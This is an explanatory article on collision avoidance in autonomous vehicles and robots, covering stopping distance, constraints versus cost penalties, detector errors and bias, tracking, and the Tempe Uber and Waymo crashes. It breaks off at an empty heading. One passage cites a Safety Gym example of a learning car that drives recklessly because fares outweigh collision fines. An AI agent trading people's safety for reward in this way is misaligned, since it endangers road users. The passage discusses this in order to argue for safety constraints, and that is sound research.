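# Collision avoidance as a safety constraint for robots and autonomous vehicles

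## What a collision-avoidance constraint is

Collision avoidance is the branch of robotics and vehicle engineering that aims to keep moving machines from hitting people, other machines and fixed objects. It covers warehouse robots, robot arms that share a workspace with people, and road vehicles. For road vehicles, engineers distinguish between automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems. An automated driving system is hardware and software that does all the driving without a human driver, at least within set conditions. A driver-assistance system steers, brakes or accelerates while a human driver must supervise. Both need a rule about collisions. Engineers can write the rule as a penalty, which the machine weighs against speed and comfort, or as a safety constraint, a condition that every chosen action must satisfy.

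The rule is hard to apply because the machine never has a complete and correct picture of its surroundings. For example, a vehicle may be travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h, or about 45 mph) on a dry, straight road when its sensors detect something in the lane 60 metres ahead. The object could be a stalled car, a person, a mattress or a drifting plastic bag, and the software cannot yet identify it with confidence.

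### From sensor to brake

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides an automated vehicle's work into sensing, planning and acting. Sensing in this broad sense includes several steps, each of which can fail differently.

The raw measurements come from cameras, radar and lidar. *Survey of Autonomous Vehicles’ Collision Avoidance Algorithms* (Hamidaoui, Talhaoui and colleagues, 2025) describes cameras as cheap and good at recognising pedestrians, signs and lane markings, but weak in poor light. Radar times the echoes of radio waves and keeps working in rain, snow and fog. Lidar works similarly with laser light and produces a precise three-dimensional map, but it costs more and can degrade in bad weather. Most designs combine these sensors. For example, radar might return a strong echo from an object 60 metres away, closing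 at 20 m/s, while the camera shows only a pale smudge.

Classification then gives the object a class, such as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". Tracking links successive detections of one object into a track, which gives the object's speed and direction. Software usually requires several detections before it accepts a track. For *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026) built an instrumented golf cart that required an object to appear in three consecutive radar updates. This requirement removed most ghost echoes.

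Prediction extends the track into the future, and it depends heavily on the object's class. Taş and Stiller (2020), in *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving*, point out that pedestrians, bicycles and trucks each have their own set of manoeuvres, and that for some objects nobody can define a sensible set. A wrong or changing class therefore makes the prediction unreliable too, as it did before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

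Some newer systems skip the middle of this chain and use a single trained network to turn camera images into a planned motion. Designers tend to add the older components back as a safeguard. Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, trained such a network and found that it often drove into slower or stationary vehicles. In 64 per cent of its frontal collisions, the final plan contained no braking. They added a separate object detector and a hand-written braking rule, and the number of simulated scenes with an at-fault collision fell from an average of 34 to 11 out of 150. They had tuned the rule on those same 150 scenes, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

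### Stopping distance and time to collision

How long can the vehicle at 20 m/s afford to wonder what the object is? The answer depends on its stopping distance:

d = v·t + v²/(2b)

Here v is the speed, t is the response time before the brakes take effect, and b is the deceleration once they do. The first term is the distance the vehicle travels before it starts to slow, and the second is the braking distance. With t = 0.5 s and b = 7 m/s², the vehicle travels 10 m while responding and 28.6 m while braking, about 39 m in total. That leaves 21 m of the original 60, or a little over one second at 20 m/s, for the vehicle to gather more evidence before it can no longer stop in time.

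The spare second disappears on a slippery road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², where the stopping distance is exactly 60 m. On a dry road at 30 m/s, the stopping distance is 79 m. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) replays crashes from a German accident database in simulation and lists the reasons an automatic brake fails to prevent them. Most correspond to something in this calculation: a blocked view delays detection, the software overestimates the road's friction, or a change of heading causes errors in the estimate of where and when the vehicles will meet. Another reason is a trigger that permits braking too late.

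That trigger is often the time to collision, which is the time until contact if neither party changes speed, calculated as the gap divided by the closing speed. In the example it is 60/20 = 3 seconds. The measure is popular because it needs only two quantities, but it can be misleading. Three seconds is comfortable at 20 m/s, but at 40 m/s it corresponds to a gap of 120 m, which is less than the 134 m needed to stop with the same brakes.

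Hiratsuka and colleagues' braking rule uses distance instead. It takes the distance to the object ahead, subtracts a 2.5 m safety gap and the distance travelled during 0.4 s of latency, and computes the deceleration needed to stop in what remains. For a stationary object 60 m away, this is about 4 m/s², above the rule's 3 m/s² trigger, so the vehicle would start braking at once. But the detector only reports seven classes of traffic object, and only when its confidence exceeds 0.5, so a mattress would not trigger the brake.

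### Constraint and cost

Suppose the planner has three options for the object ahead, and its designer has set the penalty for a collision equal to 5,000 seconds of delay. The figures are invented, but a cost-based planner does this kind of arithmetic.

| Plan | Chance of collision | Delay | Total cost (delay + chance × 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 1 in 1,000 | 0 s | 5.0 |
| Slow down early | 1 in 200,000 | 6 s | 6.0 |
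| Stop and wait | 1 in 1,000,000 | 15 s | 15.0 |

A planner that only adds up costs keeps its speed. Over a thousand such encounters, it would save 100 minutes of driving and, on average, hit something once. Adding a constraint that no plan may carry a collision risk above 1 in 100,000 rules out keeping speed, no matter how much it saves. The planner then chooses the lower-cost of the remaining two plans, which is to slow down early. The cost still determines which of the permitted plans is chosen, but no longer how much danger is acceptable.

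Doubling the collision penalty to 10,000 would make slowing down the best-scoring plan in this table. But if heavy traffic then raised the delay from 6 to 12 seconds, keeping speed would score best again, even though the danger had not changed. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for training agents, came with a similar example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. The car may make more money by driving recklessly if the trips pay well enough. The alternative is to choose an acceptable collision rate first and then adjust the fine until the car meets it.

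That last formulation tolerates some collisions. A collision-avoidance constraint can forbid all contact under stated assumptions, or it can limit the probability of contact, which engineers call a chance constraint. For example, the planner in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) minimises expected cost while capping, at each step of the plan, the probability that the robot's outline overlaps any obstacle.

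Planners can also combine the two. Taş and Stiller require that the vehicle always be able to stop before reaching the object, however doubtful the object's existence. Within that limit, how strongly the vehicle reacts depends on the probability that the object exists. In the example, the vehicle would slow gently during the spare second and brake hard only if the object turned out to be real.

A strict ban on contact is not always the right rule. A household robot may be unable to cross a cluttered room without touching something, and brushing against a cushion harms nobody. *CaSCo* (2026) describes a planner that penalizes contact instead of forbidding it, and simulates the consequences because a harmless push can topple something fragile next to the object pushed. The case for a constraint is strongest where collisions cause grave harm and there is constant temptation to trade safety for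 other goals, as in road traffic.

AI safety researchers often use collisions as an example for much the same reason. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei list robots and vehicles that must not physically harm people first among the safety concerns for agents that learn by trial and error. They argue for keeping safety requirements separate from the reward, because too small a penalty teaches unsafe behaviour, too large a one can stop the agent learning anything, and the designer cannot check which penalty is right before training. Current benchmarks also treat collisions as constraints. *CRAX* (2026) includes collision with solid obstacles in the first of its five constraint types, and the navigation tasks in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) count each collision as one unit and require the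 total to stay under a threshold. Later sections discuss constrained reinforcement learning only as one way of enforcing the rule against collisions.

### What the vehicle can be unsure about

The collision probabilities in the table were assumed. A real vehicle has to estimate them, and they combine four kinds of uncertainty that behave quite differently.

One uncertainty is what the object is. Software typically expresses this as a number between 0 and 1 for each class, such as 0.4 for vehicle, 0.3 for pedestrian and 0.3 for "other". An object that takes up space but fits no known class with confidence is called an unidentified object. Another uncertainty is the object's position and speed. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains that engineers express this as a spread of possible values or a confidence interval. If the object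 is 60 m away, an error of one metre along the road barely changes the decision, but an error of one metre sideways may change whether the object appears to be in the lane.

The object's future motion is also uncertain. A perfectly located, correctly labelled pedestrian can still step left, step right or stand still. Finally, there may be an object the sensors cannot see, such as a child behind the stalled car. Taş and Stiller classify this as uncertainty of existence, which also covers "phantoms", or detections where no object exists.

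Watching a little longer often helps the vehicle determine an object's class and position. Phantom detections typically fade within half a second, but a vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 10 m in that time. Waiting helps much less with predicting people's intentions, since they can change their minds. It doesn't help detect the child behind the car while the view stays blocked, so the vehicle has to slow down or move to get a better angle.

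### False alarms and missed detections

The software must decide whether to brake based on uncertain evidence. A false alarm is a report of a hazard that doesn't exist, and a missed detection is a failure to report a real one. Some real obstacles look faint, and some shadows and reflections look solid, so moving the detection threshold to reduce false alarms increases missed detections, and vice versa.

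Akula and colleagues' golf cart shows this clearly because its obstacle test has only one adjustable threshold. Radar picks out a patch of the camera image, and the software calculates the share of pixels in it that lie on edges. If the share is high enough, the system treats the patch as containing an obstacle, without identifying what it is. On 317 labelled frames, a threshold of 2.5 per cent gave 80 false alarms and 1 missed detection. Raising it to 8 per cent cut the false alarms to 24 but increased the misses to 29. They kept the lower threshold, and the cart braked in all 33 staged emergencies, but also in all three staged runs where it should not have.

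Hiratsuka and colleagues faced the same choice with more parameters to adjust. They compared settings by replaying recorded simulations. The loosest setting braked at least a second before impact in 36 of 41 frontal collisions, but also braked in 38 of 62 runs where nothing went wrong. Cars parked at the kerb caused much of the unnecessary braking, because the boxes the detector drew around them extended into the vehicle's path. The setting they deployed used a narrower corridor, and braked in time in 29 of the 41 collisions and unnecessarily in 19 of the 62 other runs. They inspected 12 collisions that remained in one full set of simulations, and 6 involved obstacles about two metres to the side that had entered the corridor too late or never.

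Designers of a last-resort brake may deliberately accept more missed collisions in exchange for less false braking. The brake in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) activated in only 1.12 per cent of simulated crossing trials that needed no braking. It also failed to activate in 8,387 of the 34,663 crossing collisions that braking could have avoided, or roughly a quarter. That miss rate would be alarming in a car's only brake, but it may be tolerable in a backup, because the main system should already have dealt with most of those cases.

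Missed obstacles and needless braking can both cause collisions, so a primary system should not simply brake at everything. In the simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), a lead vehicle that vanished from perception for more than 0.4 s on a highway led to a collision in 27.3 per cent of runs, because the controller treated it as a new object when it reappeared. In Hiratsuka and colleagues' first set of simulations with the emergency brake, the number of scenes in which another vehicle hit their automated vehicle from behind rose from 15 to 25.

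Errors of the same type can also differ in severity. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores a missed object by the braking or steering it would require, and a false object by the speed the vehicle would lose in response. One false object called for only mild braking in any single frame, but it would have slowed the vehicle by 17.5 m/s over 24 frames. A simple count of errors would give it the same weight as a brief false detection at the roadside.

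United States regulators have written both demands into law. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the online federal code (eCFR), applies to most new light vehicles built from September 2029. A car travelling at up to 80 km/h must stop itself without touching a stationary test vehicle. It must also drive over a steel plate, like those used to cover roadworks, without braking hard, even though the plate is a large metal object directly in its path.

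### Why nobody can promise "never collide"

Even with perfect perception, a vehicle could not be guaranteed to avoid every collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car on a highway surrounded by other cars. If one of them swerves into it, nothing the surrounded car can do is certain to prevent contact. Forbidding the car from ever getting into that position would, in their words, amount to "staying in the parking lot". Stopping distance also makes some collisions unavoidable. If a person steps out from behind a van 15 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, the vehicle covers 10 m during its response time, and after braking fully over the remaining 5 m it is still travelling at about 18 m/s.

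A usable constraint therefore has to include assumptions about how others will behave, such as the hardest the car in front will brake or the fastest a pedestrian will run. Formal distance rules turn these limits into required gaps. Making more assumptions allows smaller gaps but gives the guarantee more ways to fail. With fewer assumptions, the vehicle obstructs others more. In the extreme case, where the car in front might stop instantly, every vehicle would have to leave enough room to stop before reaching the current position of the car ahead, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should set these limits, since the limits determine what risks a vehicle may impose on other people.

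## Classifying and tracking objects

Knowing how fast pedestrians can run helps a vehicle only if its software has classified the object ahead as a pedestrian. The software repeats this classification many times a second, and it must also link each new detection to the right track.

### From measurements to labelled boxes

Most current detectors are neural networks trained on recordings in which people have drawn a box around each object and labelled it. *FastBEVFusion* (Sanitz, Gülsoylu et al., 2026) describes a typical detector that uses cameras and lidar. One network converts the camera images into features, lists of numbers that summarise each patch of the picture. Another groups the lidar points into vertical columns 20 cm wide and summarises each column. The software places both sets of features on a grid seen from above, merges them, and passes the result to a final network that outputs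 boxes, each with a position, a size, a heading and a score for each class.

Merging camera and lidar data is the difficult step, because a camera shows an object's direction but not its distance. Sanitz and colleagues spread each image feature along the whole line of sight and train the network to find the distance at which the feature matches the lidar data. When they added the camera and lidar grids together instead, their accuracy score fell from 63.4 to 15.7 out of 100.

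Designers can also combine sensor data earlier or later in processing, which affects which mistakes one sensor can correct for another. *CLOCs-R* (Beuck, Nguyen and Dhakal, 2026) reviews the main options. PointPainting attaches the camera's class scores to individual lidar points, so it cannot help with an object that returned no points. CLOCs compares the boxes proposed by separate camera and lidar detectors, then rescores the lidar boxes by how well they match the camera's. It works with any pair of camera and lidar detectors, but it cannot add an object that the lidar detector never proposed.

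Distant objects are harder to classify because they return fewer lidar points. Beuck and colleagues show a recorded frame in which a car 14 m away received about 2,000 points and a car 63 m away received 39. A pedestrian at that range is an even smaller target. Radar reaches 250 m or more, works in the dark and measures speed directly from the Doppler shift of the echo, but its returns are sparse and give no reliable height information. The Doppler shift also reveals only motion towards or away from the sensor, so someone walking straight across the road produces almost no shift.

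### How accurate detectors are

Researchers usually compare detectors on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. The standard score is mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer false ones. It is averaged over the object classes and runs from 0 to 100, but it is not the percentage of objects found. *SARFusion* (2026) reports both mAP and another common score, which also accounts for errors in position, size, heading and speed.

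More accurate detectors tend to be slower. In Sanitz and colleagues' comparison, a detector called IS-FUSION scored 72.8 mAP but took 313 milliseconds per frame. Their own detector scored 63.4 in 41 milliseconds, and a lighter version scored 62.1 in 17. The timings come from different graphics processors, so they are only roughly comparable. At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels 6.3 m in 313 milliseconds and 0.3 m in 17. The slowest detector's delay would use up nearly a third of the 21 m margin in the earlier example.

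Detection scores drop sharply at long range. Beuck and colleagues cite a camera-radar detector that beat a well-known lidar detector on cars 30 to 100 m away, yet scored only 7.0 for cars between 60 and 100 m. The lidar used for nuScenes is rated only to 70 m, so better sensors should score higher. A vehicle also has many chances to detect an object as it approaches, so missing it in one frame rarely matters, but missing or mislabelling it in many consecutive frames does.

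### Who gets missed

A detector's average score can hide large differences between groups of people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight camera-based pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images. They included only people at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, which left out the hardest cases. On average the detectors missed 43.9 per cent of children and 23.8 per cent of adults. At night they missed 63.2 per cent of children and 37.7 per cent of adults.

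Even Cascade RCNN, one of the strongest detectors, missed 26.6 per cent of children but only 5.1 per cent of adults. Li and colleagues suggest that size explains much of this gap, since children fill fewer pixels and the detectors missed small figures of all ages more often. The data included only 591 labelled children, against 19,524 adults, and just 68 of those children were in the one dataset recorded entirely at night, but the difference in miss rates was significant for all eight detectors.

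The evidence on other groups is weaker. Li and colleagues found no meaningful difference between men and women by day, but at night the detectors missed 36.6 per cent of women and 33.2 per cent of men. They found no significant average difference by skin tone, but earlier studies summarised in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) did find worse detection of people with darker skin, so the question remains open. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), which also tested eight detectors, found that a pedestrian's pose affected detection too. All these results come from research detectors, and those in Li and colleagues' study are several years old and use only cameras. The results are a reason to test each group separately, but we can't infer from them how often a particular fleet in 2026 misses a child.

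Roughly 75 per cent of deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users occur in the dark, according to a figure cited in *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026). *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, of how clothing affects automatic brakes at night. Researchers drove three 2023 vehicles at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the track. The table gives the average reduction in speed with low-beam headlights.

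| Car | Crosswalk lighting | Black clothing | White clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on limbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

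The Honda and the Mazda did worst with the reflective strips, not with dark clothing. The strips help human drivers because their moving pattern looks like a person walking. The IIHS researchers suspect that the strips confused the sensors, but they don't know how. The Subaru's results show that equipment already on sale can solve the problem.

The American Automobile Association's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) tested four car models from 2024 and 2025 at the same speed. They avoided the dummy in 60 per cent of night-time runs, up from none in the association's 2019 tests. High-visibility clothing helped some of the cars at night and made others fail to detect the dummy at all. These cars use driver-assistance systems, and automated driving systems usually have more sensors. Even when a system detects someone at night, it still has to predict what they will do.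 *NightSteps* (2026) notes that researchers know little about how well prediction models anticipate crossing in the dark, because they have so little night-time data.

### Turning detections into tracks

A detector starts afresh with each frame. A tracker connects the results, most often with a Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate of each object's position and velocity along with a measure of how uncertain they are. The filter repeats three steps:

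1. Predict where the object should be now: new position = old position + velocity × elapsed time. The uncertainty grows, because the object may have sped up or turned.
2. Match the new detections to the predicted positions, usually by choosing the nearest plausible pairs.
3. Correct each prediction by moving it part of the way towards its matched detection.

The size of the correction depends on the relative uncertainty of the prediction and the measurement. In one dimension, the filter moves its estimate a fraction K = P/(P + R) of the way from the prediction to the measurement, where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. For example, if the filter predicts that a pedestrian is 3.0 m to the left of the vehicle's path, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m, and the detector measures 3.4 m, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, then K = 0.16/(0.16 + 0.09)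 = 0.64. The new estimate is 3.0 + 0.64 × 0.4 = 3.26 m, and its standard deviation falls to 0.24 m. Over several frames, the filter also uses these corrections to estimate the pedestrian's velocity.

An object's class also affects how it should be tracked. A truck cannot change direction as abruptly as a pedestrian, so its predicted position should become uncertain more slowly. Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026) point out in *CANMOT* that most practical trackers nevertheless use the same noise settings for every class. They found that class-specific settings improved tracking on nuScenes and substantially reduced identity switches, in which a tracker confuses one object with another. They also found that standard trackers were severely overconfident, meaning that objects were often further from their estimated positions than the stated uncertainty allowed. A planner that relies on these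 uncertainty estimates will leave too little room around objects.

Some newer trackers learn the matching from data. *FutrTrack* (Teye, Maoz and Rottmann, 2025) uses no explicit motion model and scores 74.7 on nuScenes in AMOTA, a common tracking measure that penalises misses, false alarms and identity switches. Objects outside the trained classes remain much harder to track. *NOVA* (2026) raised the score for such objects on nuScenes from 2.2 to 22.4, a large improvement but still a poor result. On another dataset, the score stayed below zero because the underlying detections were so noisy.

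### Why the label changes the path

Designers usually build assumptions about each class of object into the prediction. They assume that vehicles follow lanes, that cyclists mostly do too, and that pedestrians walk along pavements or over crossings. These assumptions work well most of the time and let a vehicle pass oncoming traffic without braking for every car.

The way software classifies an object can change the path it predicts for that object, even though the sensors may have located it to within centimetres. For example, a person pushing a bicycle across the road is 3.5 m to the left of an approaching vehicle's path and walking towards that path at 1.4 m/s, so they will reach it in 2.5 seconds. If the software labels them a pedestrian and uses their measured velocity, it predicts this correctly, and the vehicle has a reason to slow down. If it labels them a vehicle, it may predict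 that they will turn and drive along the neighbouring lane. If it labels them "other" and assumes that unknown objects stay still, it predicts that they will remain 3.5 m to the left. Neither of the last two predictions gives the vehicle a reason to slow down.

A change of label causes another problem if the software starts a new track each time. With only one recorded position, the software can't calculate the object's sideways velocity, so it must assume whatever motion the new class implies. The software in the automated test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, worked this way.

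### The Tempe crash

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue, a street-lit road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV was approaching at about 44 mph, controlled by an experimental automated driving system built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group and supervised by a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the vehicle's records to reconstruct what the software did.

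| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between the left lane and static |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
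| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane, directly in its path |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, when she was about 350 feet (107 m) away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and did not place her fully in the SUV's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

The NTSB's supporting *Vehicle Automation Report* explains the rules behind these predictions. The software gave each vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal, treated them as static, and ignored them unless they were directly in the SUV's path. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions, so with each new label it treated a woman who had been walking steadily across the road as an object that had only just appeared.

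At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the label had lasted long enough for the software to use some tracking history, but it still predicted travel along the left lane. The goal attached to the class seems to have outweighed the observed movement, so losing the history was not the only fault. Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from their measured velocity, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Uber's operators encountered jaywalkers often enough for the company to cover them in training, and its test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

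At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around the object to the right. By 1.2 seconds she had moved too far across for that to work, and the system classified the situation as an emergency. Its designers had defined an emergency as any situation in which preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration (jerk) faster than 5 m/s³.

The system then waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, to keep false alarms from causing violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over, but the system didn't alert her. When the second ended, the software would brake up to its limits if that could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, instead of braking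 at its maximum to make the impact less severe.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

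### What braking could have done

The following estimates are not the NTSB's, but they use its recorded speeds and the limits built into the software. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and was about 22 m from the point of collision. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have given an impact speed of

v = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s, or about 18 mph.

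That assumes immediate full braking, which the jerk limit did not allow. If the deceleration had risen from zero by 5 m/s³, the speed after t seconds would have been 19.3 − 2.5t², and the SUV would have covered the 22 m in about 1.2 seconds and hit her at about 35 mph. So removing the one-second delay alone would have made little difference, because the braking force would hardly have had time to build up. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have been about 24 mph.

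The earlier failure to brake mattered more. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the SUV was 74 m from the collision point, and steady braking at 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time. Even at 2.5 seconds, with about 48 m left, braking that built up to about 5.4 m/s² could have stopped it without exceeding either limit, so a correct prediction at that point would have prevented the crash without emergency braking.

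The SUV also had Volvo's factory-fitted automatic brake, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere, and the brake module could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. Its brake would have acted 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 versions, the SUV would have slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, gave broadly similar results.

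### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with software that kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. The software could also predict that a pedestrian intended to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking even when it could only make an impact less severe, and kept Volvo's automatic brake on.

Uber then replayed the crash in simulation with a September 2018 version of the software. According to the NTSB, the company reported that the new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross and began braking more than four seconds before that impact, which avoided the collision in the simulation.

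This result is encouraging, but it doesn't test the most important repair. The new software labeled the object correctly, so the replay doesn't show how it would have performed if the label had kept changing. The software also included other improvements, and Uber ran the simulation itself. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. False alarms matter more at higher speeds, where sudden braking is more dangerous.

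### A truck pointing the wrong way

A vehicle can also label an object correctly but predict its path wrongly. On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo taxi in Phoenix, Arizona, came up behind a tow truck that was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup hung at an angle across two lanes, and the taxi hit it. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed in February, covers 444 vehicles, whose software Waymo had already updated between 20 December and 12 January.

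In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the truck and the pickup, which led its software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. Neither document gives the predicted path. A vehicle normally goes roughly where it points, but the pickup was moving backwards and partly sideways. The software had detected an object whose motion contradicted the usual model for vehicles, much as the woman's steady walk in Tempe had contradicted the models for vehicles and bicycles. The second collision illustrates that cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake, so one unusual object can cause several collisions.

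### Keeping the history and several labels

The most direct lesson is that a tracker should keep an object's history when its label changes. The woman in Tempe followed a continuous path across the road even as the software reclassified her. If the software had kept her past positions, it could have estimated her sideways speed without settling on a class.

The software can also carry several labels forward at once and make a prediction for each. Suppose it gives an object a 0.3 probability of being a pedestrian who is crossing, and divides the other 0.7 between classes whose models predict no sideways movement. Over the next half second the object moves 0.7 m sideways, as a person walking at 1.4 m/s would. If the typical error in measuring that movement is 0.3 m, the observation is about 15 times as likely under the crossing model as under the others. Bayes' rule then raises the probability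 of crossing to

(0.3 × 15) / (0.3 × 15 + 0.7) ≈ 0.87.

The numbers in this example are invented and the motion models are crude, but they show how the two lessons depend on each other. The calculation needs the object's earlier position, so software that discards an object's history whenever its label changes cannot do it. Software that keeps only the most likely label would have dropped the crossing model before the evidence arrived. Passing all the probabilities to the planner also lets it start slowing the vehicle gently while the label is still uncertain, and researchers have measured this benefit.

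Each extra label adds computation, and a planner that allows for every unlikely path will brake for people who are just standing at the kerb. The approach also works only if at least one of the motion models is roughly right. None may be right for a mattress sliding off a trailer, so a vehicle is safer relying on occupancy, which records that something fills the space without classifying it.

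## Treating unidentified objects as hazards

Occupancy matters because a detector trained on a fixed list of classes may not report an object such as a mattress at all.

### What a fixed list of classes leaves out

An object detector trained on recordings with labelled boxes learns to treat everything outside the boxes as background, including any debris lying in the road. In use, it discards candidate objects whose highest class score is too low. It may therefore discard a fallen load, or it may assign the load to the class it most resembles.

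For *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) placed objects such as chairs and a computer monitor on quiet roads and recorded them with cameras and lidar. One network labelled a chair "other-vehicle" with high certainty, and large unfamiliar objects were commonly labelled as vehicles or pedestrians. That error is less dangerous than failing to detect the chair, because the planner still receives an obstacle, though it may predict that the chair will move like a vehicle. Small objects are easier to miss. Objects in the recordings returned fewer than 50 lidar points on average, in scans of around 100,000 points.

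A chain hung across a driveway is even harder, because a box around it would be almost entirely air. An animal returns more points, but it moves, and software without a class for deer has no model of how deer move.

Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes, 10,000 injuries and 125 deaths a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures that Nekrasov and colleagues cite. Adding more object classes to a detector helps with the most common items, but no list of classes can cover everything that might fall off a truck.

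### Occupancy grids and free space

An occupancy grid can represent obstacles without a list of known object types. Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes developed the idea in the 1980s for robots with sonar. The software divides the surroundings into cells and stores the probability that each one is occupied. When a lidar beam reflects off something in a cell, that is evidence that the cell is occupied, and the cells the beam crossed on the way are probably empty.

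To combine many beams cheaply, the software stores the log-odds L = ln(p/(1 − p)) instead of p. L is 0 when p is 0.5, and positive when the cell is more likely full than empty. If every cell starts at 0.5, each new measurement requires only an addition:

new L = old L + ln(q/(1 − q))

Here q is the probability of occupancy given the measurement alone. If q is 0.7 for a returned beam and 0.4 for a beam that passes through, each return adds 0.85 to L and each pass subtracts 0.41. Three returns give L = 2.54, or p = 0.93. If the object then moves away, the cell needs seven passes to drop back below 0.5, which takes 0.7 s at one beam per scan and ten scans a second. Designers usually cap L so that a moving animal doesn't leave a long trail of cells that still appear occupied.

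The same arithmetic shows why chains are difficult. Lidar beams 0.35° apart are about 12 cm apart at a range of 20 m, so roughly three of them cross a cell 40 cm high, and at most one will hit a thin, level chain. One return and two passes add up to 0.85 − 0.81 = 0.04, which leaves the cell at 0.51, almost where it started. A designer can let any return in a scan override the passes, which preserves the chain but also raindrops and stray reflections.

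Free-space estimation lets the vehicle drive only where measurements have shown the space to be empty. A cell that no beam has reached stays at an occupancy probability of 0.5 and counts as closed, whereas a planner that avoids only cells above, say, 0.8 would drive into it. Because the road also returns beams, software often removes the ground from the scan first and treats the remaining clusters of points as objects. Nekrasov and colleagues warn that this step is sensitive to its settings and misses many smaller objects. If the software allows for 10 cm of unevenness in the road surface, for instance, it will also remove a plank 5 cm thick.

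A vehicle can brake for occupied space without classifying what is in it, as a Cruise robotaxi did in 2023. But a filled cell does not record speed, so the software must link filled cells from scan to scan to estimate their motion, or else allow for the fastest plausible motion. If it assumed that they were stationary, it would repeat what the software in Tempe did with objects classed as "other".

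### Learned occupancy networks

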